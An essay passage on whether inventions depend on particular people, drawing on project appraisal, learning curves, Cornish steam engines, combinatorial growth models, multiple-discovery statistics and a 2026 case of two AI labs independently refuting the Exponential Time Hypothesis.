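Stopping early also risks ending good projects, since they may look bad at first. If Karnaphuli's bamboo had died in the mill's first year, the owners might have given up. Suppose a government starts 100 projects that cost £10 million each to complete, and 20 of them are good. After a tenth of the spending, a check stops every bad project but also half of the good ones. The government spends £190 million and gets ten successes. If each returns £50 million, it gains £310 million, whereas completing all 100 projects would only have broken even.

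The result reverses once a success returns more than £81 million. The government then does better by completing every project, because the ten successes lost to the check are worth more than the money it saves. Hirschman's case for getting stuck is therefore strongest when success would repay its cost many times over and early results are a poor guide to the outcome.

### When a flawed start is defensible

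Large public works are rarely cheap to abandon. Digging a tenth of a tunnel teaches an engineer something about the rock but almost nothing about how many passengers will come. Flyvbjerg cites an estimate that only 9 per cent of computer projects are abandoned, even though they are among the easiest to abandon. His comparison of costs and benefits includes only projects that opened, so it can't show how much money stopping early would have saved.

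Starting with a flawed plan is easiest to defend when the work is done in small stages, planners can soon tell from each stage whether the plan is working, and they can stop without losing much. These conditions depend on one another, because small stages without early feedback only spread the same spending over a longer period, and feedback is of little use to planners who would lose too much by acting on it.

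Being able to abandon a plan easily conflicts with Hirschman's mechanism, in which people solve problems because they are stuck with them. His own advice partly resolves this conflict. Where trouble is likely to come early, Hirschman recommended giving the project to an agency with a long-term commitment to it, and running it as a pilot that grows gradually. In a project to improve pasture in Uruguay, for example, introducing legumes into the grassland proved unexpectedly complex, but researchers gradually found solutions through experiments and applied them over a growing area. An agency can commit to a goal in this way while remaining free to drop any particular method.

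Planners do not always need to be ignorant of a project's difficulties to begin it. Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* quotes Flyvbjerg's examples of complex projects that met their budgets, including the high-speed railway from Paris to Lyon. Some promoters also only appear ignorant. After San Francisco's Transbay Terminal went about $300 million over budget, the city's former mayor Willie Brown wrote that "we always knew" the first estimate was too low. In such cases only the public is unaware of the difficulties, and it might have refused to pay had it known.

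### From dams to laws

The evidence on dams and railways applies only partly to laws. People who want a law passed have the same reasons as railway promoters to understate its costs and exaggerate its benefits, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein believe some do. But the studies of American regulation they cite, which used small samples, found errors in both directions and no systematic bias. Regulated companies sometimes find a cheaper way to comply than anyone predicted. This resembles the hiding hand, except that the ingenuity comes from the companies rather than the planners. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein judge that good and bad surprises are about equally common in regulation, so the one-in-five figure should not be applied to laws.

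Feedback is usually slower and less clear for a law than for a railway. A railway company can count its passengers in the first year, but a law against rare accidents may show no result for a decade, whether or not it works. Abandoning a law is also different from abandoning a railway. A government can repeal a law without demolishing anything, but companies may already have paid to comply, and whoever benefits from the law will defend it. Much of the harm from a bad law also falls on people who had no part in choosing it, so the calculation should include their losses, as in the last row of the table.

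A reporting rule that starts with a few companies and expires after two years unless legislators renew it is close to the £14 million case, provided someone checks the reports. A law that requires a large new agency and years of compliance before anyone can judge it is closer to the £50 million case and needs much stronger evidence at the start.

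## How small improvements and recombinations add up

Once a technology is in use, engineers can often improve it in small steps with quick feedback. The owners of a mine with a steam engine pay for its coal every month, so an engineer who alters a valve soon knows whether the change helped. The gradual account depends on many such improvements adding up.

### Costs that fall with production

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this relationship Wright's law, and the falling line it produces a learning curve. If the first unit costs *C*₁, the *n*th unit costs

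*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × *n*^(−*b*),

where *b* is larger for products whose costs fall faster. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, *b* is about 0.32. Suppose the first unit costs £1,000. The second then costs £800, the fourth £640, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, about £107, or 11 per cent of the original cost.

How long ten doublings take depends on how fast annual output grows. A factory that makes the same number of units every year doubles its cumulative output in its second year, but it needs 512 years for the tenth doubling. If its annual output instead grows by 25 per cent a year, cumulative output doubles about every three years. Ten doublings then take about 31 years, and the unit cost falls by about 7 per cent a year.

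When output grows this steadily, it is hard to tell why the cost is falling. The cost would follow the same curve even if people learned nothing from production and research elsewhere improved the technique by 7 per cent a year. Lower prices also increase sales, so falling costs may cause rising output as well as result from it. A government that subsidises early units, as several did with solar panels, can't work out from the curve alone how much the subsidised purchases will lower the price.

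The curve also doesn't show what people changed. For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), the economist Samuel Hollander studied thirty years of detailed cost data from Du Pont's rayon plants. He found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the gain in efficiency. The study is best known for finding that minor technical changes together cut costs more than major ones did.

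*The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (Meisenzahl and Mokyr, 2011) reports that John Enos found something similar in oil refining. He separated the original invention of a refining process from its later improvement, and most of the productivity growth came during the improvement stage. But these gains depended on the original process, so while the studies show that improvement matters a great deal, they don't show that invention matters less.

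### The steam engines of Cornwall

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 could pump out a flooded mine, but it burned a lot of coal. This mattered little at a coal mine, but the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, had to ship their coal from Wales, so their owners watched fuel use closely. They judged an engine by its duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal.

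James Watt's separate condenser greatly increased the duty of the Newcomen engine, but his patent then delayed improvements to his own engine. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes how Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged Cornish mines a third of the value of the coal they saved compared with a Newcomen engine. The partners refused to license the invention to engineers who wanted to build on it, and they obstructed Jonathan Hornblower, who in 1781 had developed an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders. But Boulton might not have invested in Watt's engine without the prospect of royalties.

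The patent expired in 1800, and for about a decade the mine owners neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine. Joel Lean, a respected manager, compiled it, and it continued until 1904. Around 1811 the engineer Richard Trevithick also built a new type of engine, which he did not patent. It used high-pressure steam and cut off the supply partway through the stroke, so the steam already in the cylinder kept pushing the piston as it expanded.

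Other engineers copied the design. They raised the pressure, cut off the steam earlier, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. The engineer William Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, found it difficult to say "precisely when, how, or by whom" these improvements were made.

The figures in the table come from Nuvolari, from Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) and from Grace's Guide, a reference site on British industrial history.

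| Engines | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|
| Fifteen engines at Newcastle, 1769 (average) | 5.6 |
| John Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.5 |
| Watt's engine, once fully developed | 26 |
| Seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall, 1793 (average) | 19.6 |
| Cornish engines, 1798 (average) | about 17 |
| Cornish engines, 1821 (average) | 28 |
| Cornish engines, 1844 (average) | above 50 |
| Best Cornish engines, 1844 | above 100 |

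Between 1821 and 1844 the average duty rose by about 2.5 per cent a year, which cut the coal needed for a given job by more than 40 per cent. Watt's engine had nearly three times the duty of Smeaton's, and by 1844 the best Cornish engines had reached about four times the duty of Watt's. Some of the later gain came from a substantial change by a known person, Trevithick's use of high-pressure steam, rather than from small steps.

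The improvements also outpaced scientific theory. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer, assuming heat was a kind of fluid, calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated. Six years later, even the average Cornish engine had passed his limit.

Nuvolari gives several reasons why the mines shared their data. Investors usually held shares in more than one mine, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers for one engine at a time, and a good published figure helped an engineer win the next job. And because no theory could reliably predict an engine's duty, comparing existing engines was the best guide to designing a new one.

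Cornish engineers also largely stopped taking out patents. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, counts 12 Cornish patents among the 128 that Britain granted for steam power from 1698 to 1812. He counts only 9 among the 1,007 granted from 1813 to 1852, when Cornwall led the country in fuel efficiency. Arthur Woolf patented an engine in 1804 and tried to sell it to Cornish mines on terms like Boulton and Watt's, but most owners waited for the patent to expire in 1818. Woolf did not patent the better valve he invented in 1823.

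It is harder to say how much of the improvement the monthly reports caused, because they began at almost the same time as Trevithick's engine, and copper mining was expanding rapidly, which gave engineers many new engines to build. The decade of neglect after 1800 does suggest that ending the patent alone was not enough. Publishing the data was not enough either, since the Cornish figures were available throughout Britain, but most engineers outside Cornwall kept to Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s. Many of them worked where coal was cheaper and had less reason to save it.

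### The people who made inventions work

Most people who improve machines leave little record of their work. Meisenzahl and Mokyr looked for those who did leave records, and divided the people behind Britain's Industrial Revolution into three groups. Major inventors solved a problem that had blocked progress. "Tweakers" corrected the faults of an invention, adapted it to new uses or combined it with something else. Implementers could build, install and maintain complicated machines, but did not need to be creative.

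The researchers collected the biographies of 759 tweakers and implementers born between 1660 and 1830. All were men except Eleanor Coade, who invented a process for making artificial stone. About two-thirds of those with a known education had served an apprenticeship, and a quarter had attended university. Formal schooling played a small part even among people born after 1800.

Forty per cent of the sample never took out a patent. This share was only 19 per cent in textiles but 65 per cent among instrument makers, so historians who generalise from textiles are likely to overstate the role of patents. About 62 per cent of the whole sample owned a business or worked for themselves for at least part of their careers. Many made money by selling a slightly better product before their competitors could, or by building a reputation that brought in work.

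Such a lead could be short. William Aspdin, whose father had patented an early form of Portland cement, discovered how to make a much better one in the early 1840s. Within about two years a rival, Isaac Charles Johnson, had developed a cement that was better still, and after Aspdin went bankrupt in 1855, Johnson bought his cement works. This is some evidence that others could make such improvements quickly, though Johnson was following Aspdin's idea and might have taken much longer without it.

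The sample has the same survivorship bias as the biographies of famous inventors. Because it covers only Britain, it also can't show that Britain had more skilled people than France or Germany.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr base that comparison on the behaviour of foreigners. Manufacturers on the Continent sent spies to Britain and hired British workers, although British law prohibited skilled workers from emigrating until 1824. John Holker took skilled workers from Lancashire to the new cotton industry in Rouen, and in 1756 the French government made him an inspector of manufactures with a mandate to recruit more. This was before Watt's engine and the main inventions in cotton spinning, so Britain's advantage in skill can't have resulted only from industrialisation.

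Mokyr thinks Britain needed both elite inventors and skilled artisans. Europe had had sophisticated artisans since the late Middle Ages, so they had plenty of time to produce an Industrial Revolution by themselves if they could have. Without new principles, their improvements would have run into diminishing returns. But inventors without skilled workers would have produced only curiosities, as Leonardo da Vinci did. In 1765 Watt complained that his main difficulty in building engines was "always smith-work". He later depended on John Wilkinson to bore accurate cylinders, and on employees such as William Murdoch to improve the engines.

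Britain also profited from inventions made elsewhere. The French chemist Claude Berthollet developed chlorine bleaching and Nicolas Appert invented food canning, but both inventions first came into substantial use in Britain. A country could therefore do without a particular inventor if it had people who could make foreign inventions work. It probably didn't need any particular mechanic either, but it did need mechanics as a group.

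### Combining what already exists

Tweakers often improved a machine by combining it with something else. Some theorists think such combinations explain technological change in general. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything people could make next by combining what they already have. Hundreds of thousands of years ago, it included an axe with a handle but not a train, which the steam engine later made possible (ProSocial World, 2025).

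Kauffman, the economist Roger Koppl and others turned this idea into an equation. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, published it first, and Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Technology*, developed it further. It can be written as

*M*ₜ₊₁ − *M*ₜ = *P* × (α₁*N*₁ + α₂*N*₂ + α₃*N*₃ + …).

- *M*ₜ is the number of different types of goods that exist in period *t*, so the left-hand side is the number of new types that people add in one period.
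- *N*₁ is the number of single goods they could modify, *N*₂ the number of pairs they could combine, *N*₃ the number of groups of three, and so on.
- α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the shares of those single goods, pairs and groups that are plausible starting points for something new. The shares get smaller as the groups get larger.
- *P* is the probability that a plausible attempt produces a new good worth more than whatever it displaces.

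The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods make 45 pairs, 20 goods make 190 and 100 goods make 4,950.

A simplified version with only pairs shows what follows from this. The number of pairs is roughly *M*²/2. If one pair in a thousand yields a new good each period, the stock grows by about 0.0005*M*² a period. Treating time as continuous, the stock after *t* periods is

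*M* = *M*₀ / (1 − *kM*₀*t*),

where *M*₀ is the starting stock and *k* is the success rate, here 0.0005. With ten goods at the start, people at first add one new good about every 20 periods. The stock takes about 100 periods to reach 20. It reaches 100 after about 180 periods and 1,000 after about 198, and near period 200 the formula gives an infinite number of goods. No economy can have infinitely many goods, so the formula must stop applying before then. But it does reproduce a long period of near-stagnation followed by a sudden takeoff, with no change in how people invent.

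The wait until the explosion is 1/(*kM*₀), so doubling the success rate halves it:

| Success rate *k* | Periods to reach 20 goods | Periods to reach 100 goods | Periods to the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 200 | 360 | 400 |
| 0.0005 | 100 | 180 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 90 | 100 |

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, proved that the expected wait is also proportional to 1/*P* in a version with chance events and combinations of any size. In one example, the expected wait is about 242 periods, with a standard deviation of about 12. Chance therefore usually shifts the date by about 5 per cent, whereas halving *P* would double the wait.

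### Whether the Industrial Revolution was inevitable

For most of history, world output per person stayed between about $450 and $700 a year in 1990 prices. It reached about $870 by 1870 and over $7,600 by 2008. In the 2018 paper, Koppl and colleagues argue that their equation is enough to explain this pattern. In their account, people had been tinkering and trading in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and this was bound to end in a takeoff. *Explaining Technology* tests the model with 2,000 years of data on world output and with American patents filed between 1835 and 2010, and also calls the takeoff inevitable once the process had begun.

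Diamond, who defends the entrepreneur in reply to this theory, objects that its conclusion depends on numbers the modellers chose. They set *P* at about 0.0006 for all two thousand years in the model, without independent evidence for that value. They also ruled out combinations of more than four goods, although even a pencil contains wood, graphite, paint, a metal band and an eraser. In Diamond's view, they chose these values to make the curve fit, so the fit is poor evidence for the theory.

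A calculation supports him. With the published values and a starting stock of 50 goods, the equation gives about 0.28 new goods a period, 85 per cent of them from groups of four. If the formula also allowed groups of five, growth in the first period would be six times as fast. The modellers could lower *P* to compensate, but that would only confirm that the output data do not determine these values.

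He also objects to measuring technology by the variety of goods. Henry Ford's assembly line greatly increased car output without adding a new kind of car, and the iPhone replaced a separate telephone, camera and music player with one device. The equation also gives a better mop the same weight as a reusable rocket. These criticisms of the measure are fair, but they weaken the underlying idea less, since a theorist could count techniques instead of goods and weight them by value.

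His most important objection is that people and institutions can change *P*. Inventors can work harder or know more science, and governments can protect their property or seize it. Koppl and colleagues retell a Roman story in which an artisan shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor has him killed to keep the new material from reducing the value of gold. They agree that such "grabbing" lowers *P*, but argue that even a very low *P* eventually produces a takeoff.

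This is true in their model only if *P* does not keep falling towards zero. Suppose the success rate in the pairs-only example starts at 0.0005 and halves every 100 periods, because rulers become more oppressive or good combinations become harder to find. The stock then levels off at about 36 goods instead of exploding.

A takeoff may also fail if people can lose techniques. Steel and colleagues proved that when goods can disappear, the process ends in either explosion or extinction. In the pairs-only example, if people lose 1 per cent of their goods each period, losses exceed gains on average until the stock passes 20. A society that starts with 10 goods will therefore probably decline. Diamond describes how Tasmanians lost the ability to build boats after rising seas cut them off from Australia. An isolated group can lose a skill when the few people who have it die, which is much less likely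 in a large, connected population.

### Why Britain came first

Diamond's other main complaint is that the equation does not explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. In the year 1000, China had more advanced technology and a much larger population, so its people had more to combine. Koppl and colleagues had already argued that the takeoff could have happened at another time or place, and that its location was largely an accident. They also built the model for the world as a whole, so it was unlikely to predict which country would industrialize first. Still, treating Britain's lead as an accident leaves much of what historians want to know unexplained.

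Historians have proposed many causes. Diamond cites Justin Yifu Lin's argument that China's civil service examinations drew ambitious people away from invention and business. Douglass North emphasised property rights in England, and Deirdre McCloskey, after reviewing more than 25 explanations, emphasised a new respect for merchants and entrepreneurs. Diamond favours a combination, including the rule of law, property rights, low taxes and limited regulation.

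Others point to economic conditions. Robert Allen argues that high British wages encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines, and E. A. Wrigley stresses the availability of coal. Meisenzahl and Mokyr think these conditions explain the direction of invention better than its rate. High wages gave people a reason to save labour, but not the knowledge to do it. Coal favoured steam, but water power was also improving, so Britain might have industrialised without much coal, though along a different path.

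Meisenzahl and Mokyr's own explanation, the supply of skilled workers, has good support from the recruitment of British mechanics abroad. It also fits the inventions that reached Britain from the Continent. But it leaves open why Britain had so many skilled workers. No single cause seems sufficient, but they point to flexible apprenticeships, demand from mines and shipyards, a middle class that bought clocks and instruments, and Protestant refugees from France.

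Patents are one of the weaker candidate explanations. North and Diamond both count them among the property rights that encouraged invention, and patents probably helped some inventors raise money. But Watt's patent blocked other engineers, the Cornish engine improved rapidly with few patents, and two-fifths of the tweakers never held a patent.

Diamond argues that institutions can make a large difference, citing Korea. North and South shared a language, a culture and technology until 1945, and the South has since become far richer and more inventive. This is strong evidence that institutions affect how fast a country adopts technology, but weaker evidence about the pace of invention worldwide, because much of South Korea's growth came from techniques already developed elsewhere.

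The recombination model can allow for a British lead if success rates differ between countries. Suppose one country starts with 20 goods and a success rate of 0.0002, and another with 10 goods and a rate of 0.0005. If they don't exchange techniques, the first takes off after 250 periods and the second after 200. But the explanation then depends on whatever made the success rates differ, such as institutions or skills, and Koppl and colleagues set out to avoid relying on such causes.

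### How choices change the date

Even if a takeoff is certain, people's choices can affect when it happens. In the pairs-only example with ten initial goods, the takeoff comes when the success rates for each period add up to 0.1. At a constant rate of 0.0005, this takes 200 periods. If a ruler halves the rate for 100 periods and the rate then recovers, the takeoff comes after 250 periods. If people instead double the original rate for ten periods, perhaps by publishing their results as the Cornish mines did, it comes after 190.

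The takeoff is inevitable in all three cases, but its timing affects who lives to see it. If each period is a year, everyone who dies between years 200 and 250 under the ruler's policy misses a takeoff they would otherwise have seen.

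## Whether the invention would have come anyway

Even if a general takeoff is certain, a particular invention may depend on a particular person. Cornish mines might have found another way to save coal without Trevithick, but that doesn't mean somebody else would have built his engine. The usual evidence that an invention would have come anyway is multiple discovery.

### The inference from multiple discovery

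When two people reach the same result independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, the world could have lost either of them and still had the result by the later date.

The American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas used this argument in 1922, with a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) recounts that historians, engineers, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all arrived at the argument independently over the previous century and a half, and that it had hardly developed in that time.

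Robert Merton, another American sociologist, went further and thought that discoveries with only one discoverer were the exceptions that needed explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". He pointed to the English scientist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until others made them again.

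Merton's claim is hard to refute. Scientists usually drop a problem when they read that someone has solved it, so a defender of the claim can say that any discovery made by only one person would have been made by others if it hadn't been published so soon. This must sometimes be true, but a list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how often.

Merton was more cautious, accepting that discoveries were inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified, because historians see the scientists who solved a problem and rarely know how many others tried and failed. Suppose 20 scientists work on a problem, and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 61 per cent. A historian will probably find a multiple and may call the discovery inevitable.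 But if a funder had supported only five of the scientists to avoid duplication, the chance of any solution would have been 41 per cent. Merton warned research funders against saving money by cutting duplicate work in this way.

Co-discoverers can also help a discovery get noticed. Scientists often overlook published results, and Merton argued that they are less likely to miss one that several people report independently. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results in 1900. Genetics would probably have started at about the same time without Mendel.

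Merton still left room for genius. The greatest scientists took part in many multiples (discoveries that several people make independently), so other people could have made each of their discoveries, but it would have taken many people to make them all. Suppose a scientist makes 20 discoveries, each of which a different person would otherwise have made five years later. Without that scientist, all 20 would still have been made, but each would have been delayed by five years.

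### Chance and Merton's 264 cases

Merton's collection had 264 multiples from 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Dean Simonton later assembled 1,434, the largest such list, which took him a decade of manual searching, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). But chance alone would produce many multiples if enough people were looking.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, illustrated this with 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples will have no hand on them, 368 will have one, 184 will have two and 61 will have three. The numbers come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events coincide. If each available discovery attracts *μ* successful discoverers on average, the share of discoveries with exactly *k* discoverers is

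*P*(*k*) = *μ*ᵏ × e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

Merton's list contained 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three, 17 with four and 17 with five or more. In the formula, the ratio of triples to doubles is *μ*/3. That ratio is 51/179 in Merton's list, or about 0.285, so *μ* is about 0.85. The share of discoveries that nobody made is then e^(−0.85), or 43 per cent, and the share that one person made is 36 per cent. So if the model is right, the cases that people cite as proof of inevitability imply that more than two-fifths of the available discoveries went unmade during the period. Simonton used models of this kind to argue that multiples could result from chance and did not require a spirit of the age.

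However, the model predicts too few of the larger multiples. It predicts 11 quadruples where Merton found 17, and only 2 discoveries with five or more discoverers where he also found 17. This is probably because it assumes that every discovery attracts the same number of people on average. The last column of the table shows a version without that assumption, in which 1,600 ordinary discoveries have a mean of 0.6 discoverers and 80 popular ones have a mean of 3.

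| Number of discoverers | Merton's list | One mean of 0.85 | Ordinary and popular discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 490 | 882 |
| One | not counted | 419 | 539 |
| Two | 179 | 179 | 176 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| Four | 17 | 11 | 18 |
| Five or more | 17 | 2 | 15 |

The second model fits well, but only because its numbers could be adjusted to match the data, and other mixtures would fit too. Both models match the doubles and triples, yet one implies 490 missed discoveries and the other 882, so we can infer little from the list about the discoveries that aren't on it.

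The two models also differ on replaceability. Under a Poisson distribution with mean *μ*, the chance that someone else would have made a given scientist's discovery is 1 − e^(−*μ*). This chance is 57 per cent for every discovery in the first model, while in the second it is 45 per cent for an ordinary discovery and 95 per cent for a popular one.

A surplus of large multiples could have other causes. Historians study famous discoveries more closely, so they find more claimants. Researchers may also hear rumours of each other's progress, in which case some supposed multiples were never independent. We can't tell these explanations apart by counting discoverers.

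### How often two people find the same thing

A better approach is to start from all discoveries and ask what share had more than one discoverer. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy collects studies that do this. In one, Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. Assuming that the average project was half finished, Clancy puts the risk of being beaten to a result at about 2.5 per cent per project.

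Independent discoveries can be counted more reliably in structural biology, because researchers deposit almost every protein structure they work out in a shared data bank before publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. The rate looks far lower among American patents. Between 1998 and 2014 the patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, about 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million patents that could have been involved. This must be an undercount, since a dispute arises only if both inventors apply and somebody notices the overlap. Examiners also reject applications when an earlier patent covers the invention, and from these rejections Clancy estimates that people reinvent at most about 8 per cent of patented inventions within a decade.

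Clancy uses these rates to estimate how likely an idea is to stay unpublished if the researcher working on it abandons it. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea behind a typical paper stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent.

As Clancy acknowledges, the calculation depends heavily on the annual chance of discovery staying constant. If it stays at 2.5 per cent, 60 per cent of abandoned ideas remain undiscovered after 20 years. If it starts at 2.5 per cent and rises by one percentage point each year as instruments and knowledge improve, about 7 per cent remain undiscovered.

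The rate of rediscovery is also higher for more important ideas. In Hill and Stein's data, many more teams worked on proteins that looked likely to attract citations, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy supposes, for illustration, that an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year. At that rate, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is about 12 per cent.

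This largely reconciles the lists of famous multiples with the low rates among ordinary papers. People could see the value of most famous discoveries in advance, so many were looking for them. The most vulnerable discoveries are those whose importance was not apparent beforehand. Mendel's experiments with peas were probably one of these, and it took a long time for others to reach the same results.

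Wars have sometimes separated scientists for long enough to test whether each side would make the other's discoveries. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics grew less alike each year. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found, near the end of the Cold War, that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. But American mathematicians' total output and citations changed little after Soviet work became available, which suggests they hadn't been missing much they badly needed. Some of the most important Soviet results may also have already reached them.

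### Counting breakthroughs by their citations

Li and colleagues tried to replace hand-made lists with citation data. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it was based on. For a given paper, let *Nᵢ* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *Nⱼ* the number that cite both, and *Nₖ* the number that cite only its references. The index is

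*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*).

If these numbers are 300, 50 and 450, *D* is 250/800, or about 0.31. This is high, since most papers score close to zero. Li and colleagues show that a paper scores highly mainly by overtaking its most-cited reference, much as light bulbs displaced candles.

Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a disruption score (*D*) above 0.2, and treated papers that displaced the same reference as multiple discoveries. The number of papers per reference had a long tail, with more large groups than expected under a Poisson distribution. Group sizes had a similarly shaped distribution in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in a set of 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, although funding and collaboration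 affect how and when they happen.

The long tail is real, but it doesn't support that conclusion, because two papers can displace the same reference by doing different things. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) calls a new idea functionally equivalent to an old one if it does the same intellectual job in a more convincing or practical way. Kerosene lamps and electric bulbs both did the job of candles, but they were different inventions. In the citation data, 62 per cent of highly disruptive papers shared a field with their most-cited reference, against 1.5 per cent expected by chance. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, so sharing one is weak evidence that two papers made the same discovery.

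Papers that displace the same reference also may not be independent. James Watson and Francis Crick relied on Rosalind Franklin's unpublished data to work out the structure of DNA, and Franklin saw their model before her own paper appeared. *Is Science Inevitable?* nevertheless treats the structure as a discovery that Franklin and Raymond Gosling made independently of Watson and Crick. A citation doesn't prove dependence, either. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computability cites two papers by Alonzo Church, but Turing had reached his result before he saw Church's.

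The index can even miss twin discoveries. Suppose two teams make the same discovery, and one adds a citation to the other's paper just before publishing. Every later paper that cites both then counts towards *Nⱼ* for the team that added the citation and lowers its score, so its paper may not qualify as disruptive even if the other team's does.

The sample also contains only discoveries that somebody made. Li and colleagues report 624 multiple breakthroughs in their citation data. If each involved two to five papers, they would account for 10 to 25 per cent of the 12,564 papers, and most breakthroughs in the sample would have no known double. Someone else might still have made some of those, as Merton argued, but the data can't show it.

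### When two inventions are the same

Whether two inventors' work counts as the same invention matters a lot in patent law. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that independent teams produced almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. If he is right, a patent often gives one inventor a monopoly over something the public would soon have had anyway. One of his examples is the light bulb. Others had made electric lamps before Edison, and in Lemley's view Edison mainly found a better filament.

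John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied in a published critique that Lemley had misread the historical record and treated different inventions as the same one. The earlier lamps could glow, but they lacked the thin, high-resistance filament that Edison's network required.

Both sides are partly right, because the number of inventors depends on how narrowly we describe the invention. Many people before 1879 had made lamps that glowed when a current heated a solid. Far fewer had made one with a carbon conductor in a good vacuum, though the English chemist Joseph Swan demonstrated such a lamp some months before Edison's success. Swan's lamp used a fairly thick carbon rod with a low resistance, which made it less suited to a central power station. If the invention is a lamp suited to that use, Edison was ahead of Swan.

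The description of an invention should include whatever made it valuable. Swan's early lamp might have been a fair substitute for Edison's for someone who wanted to light a single house from its own generator. It could not replace Edison's lamp in his network, which needed a high-resistance filament, so the relevant question is how soon somebody else would have made one. Swan was using thin filaments by the end of 1880, which suggests a delay of only a year or two. But Edison's lamp was public by then, and Swan might have taken longer without it.

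This also helps explain why Lemley found simultaneous invention in nearly every case he studied, while disputes at the patent office were so rare. He looked at famous technologies and described them broadly, whereas patent examiners compare the exact claims of mostly obscure inventions.

### What happens when a scientist dies

Unexpected deaths provide more direct evidence, because they remove a person for reasons unrelated to the state of the science. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues, compares the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly or early with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a scientist died, their co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. For someone who would have published 20 papers in a decade, that is a loss of one or two.

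A fall this small suggests that most of the co-authors' work didn't depend on the star. But each co-author lost only one of several collaborators, and the study measured their papers, not the ones the star would have written. Their output also didn't recover, as it would have after a few years if the star had been easy to replace.

Azoulay and other colleagues then studied whole subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). The title refers to Max Planck's remark that a new truth triumphs when its opponents die. They compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early with those of similar scientists who were still alive. After a scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually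 likely to become highly cited.

Other people did fill the gap, but they took the subfield in a new direction. This is close to what William James believed about Italy and Germany, that individuals may affect the form of a change more than whether it happens. A living star also seems to have discouraged outsiders, perhaps because they expected the star's circle to resist them, so an influential person's presence can delay some discoveries while speeding up others.

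Neither study can show whether someone else would have made the stars' most famous discoveries. The stars had already published those discoveries by the time they died, so everyone else could build on them. To test whether the discoveries would have come anyway, a researcher would need to identify people who died before doing their best work, which nobody can do.

### Two results from the autumn of 2026

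Two recent mathematical results show how hard it is to establish independence, even with exact dates. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst cases need at least 2^(*δn*) steps for some fixed *δ* above zero. An algorithm refutes it if the exponent in its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly than *n*.

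On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis found by its AI, with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, and its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have learned it from there. Deciding whether the two achievements are the same is also easier than with light bulbs, because any correct algorithm that is fast enough refutes the hypothesis.

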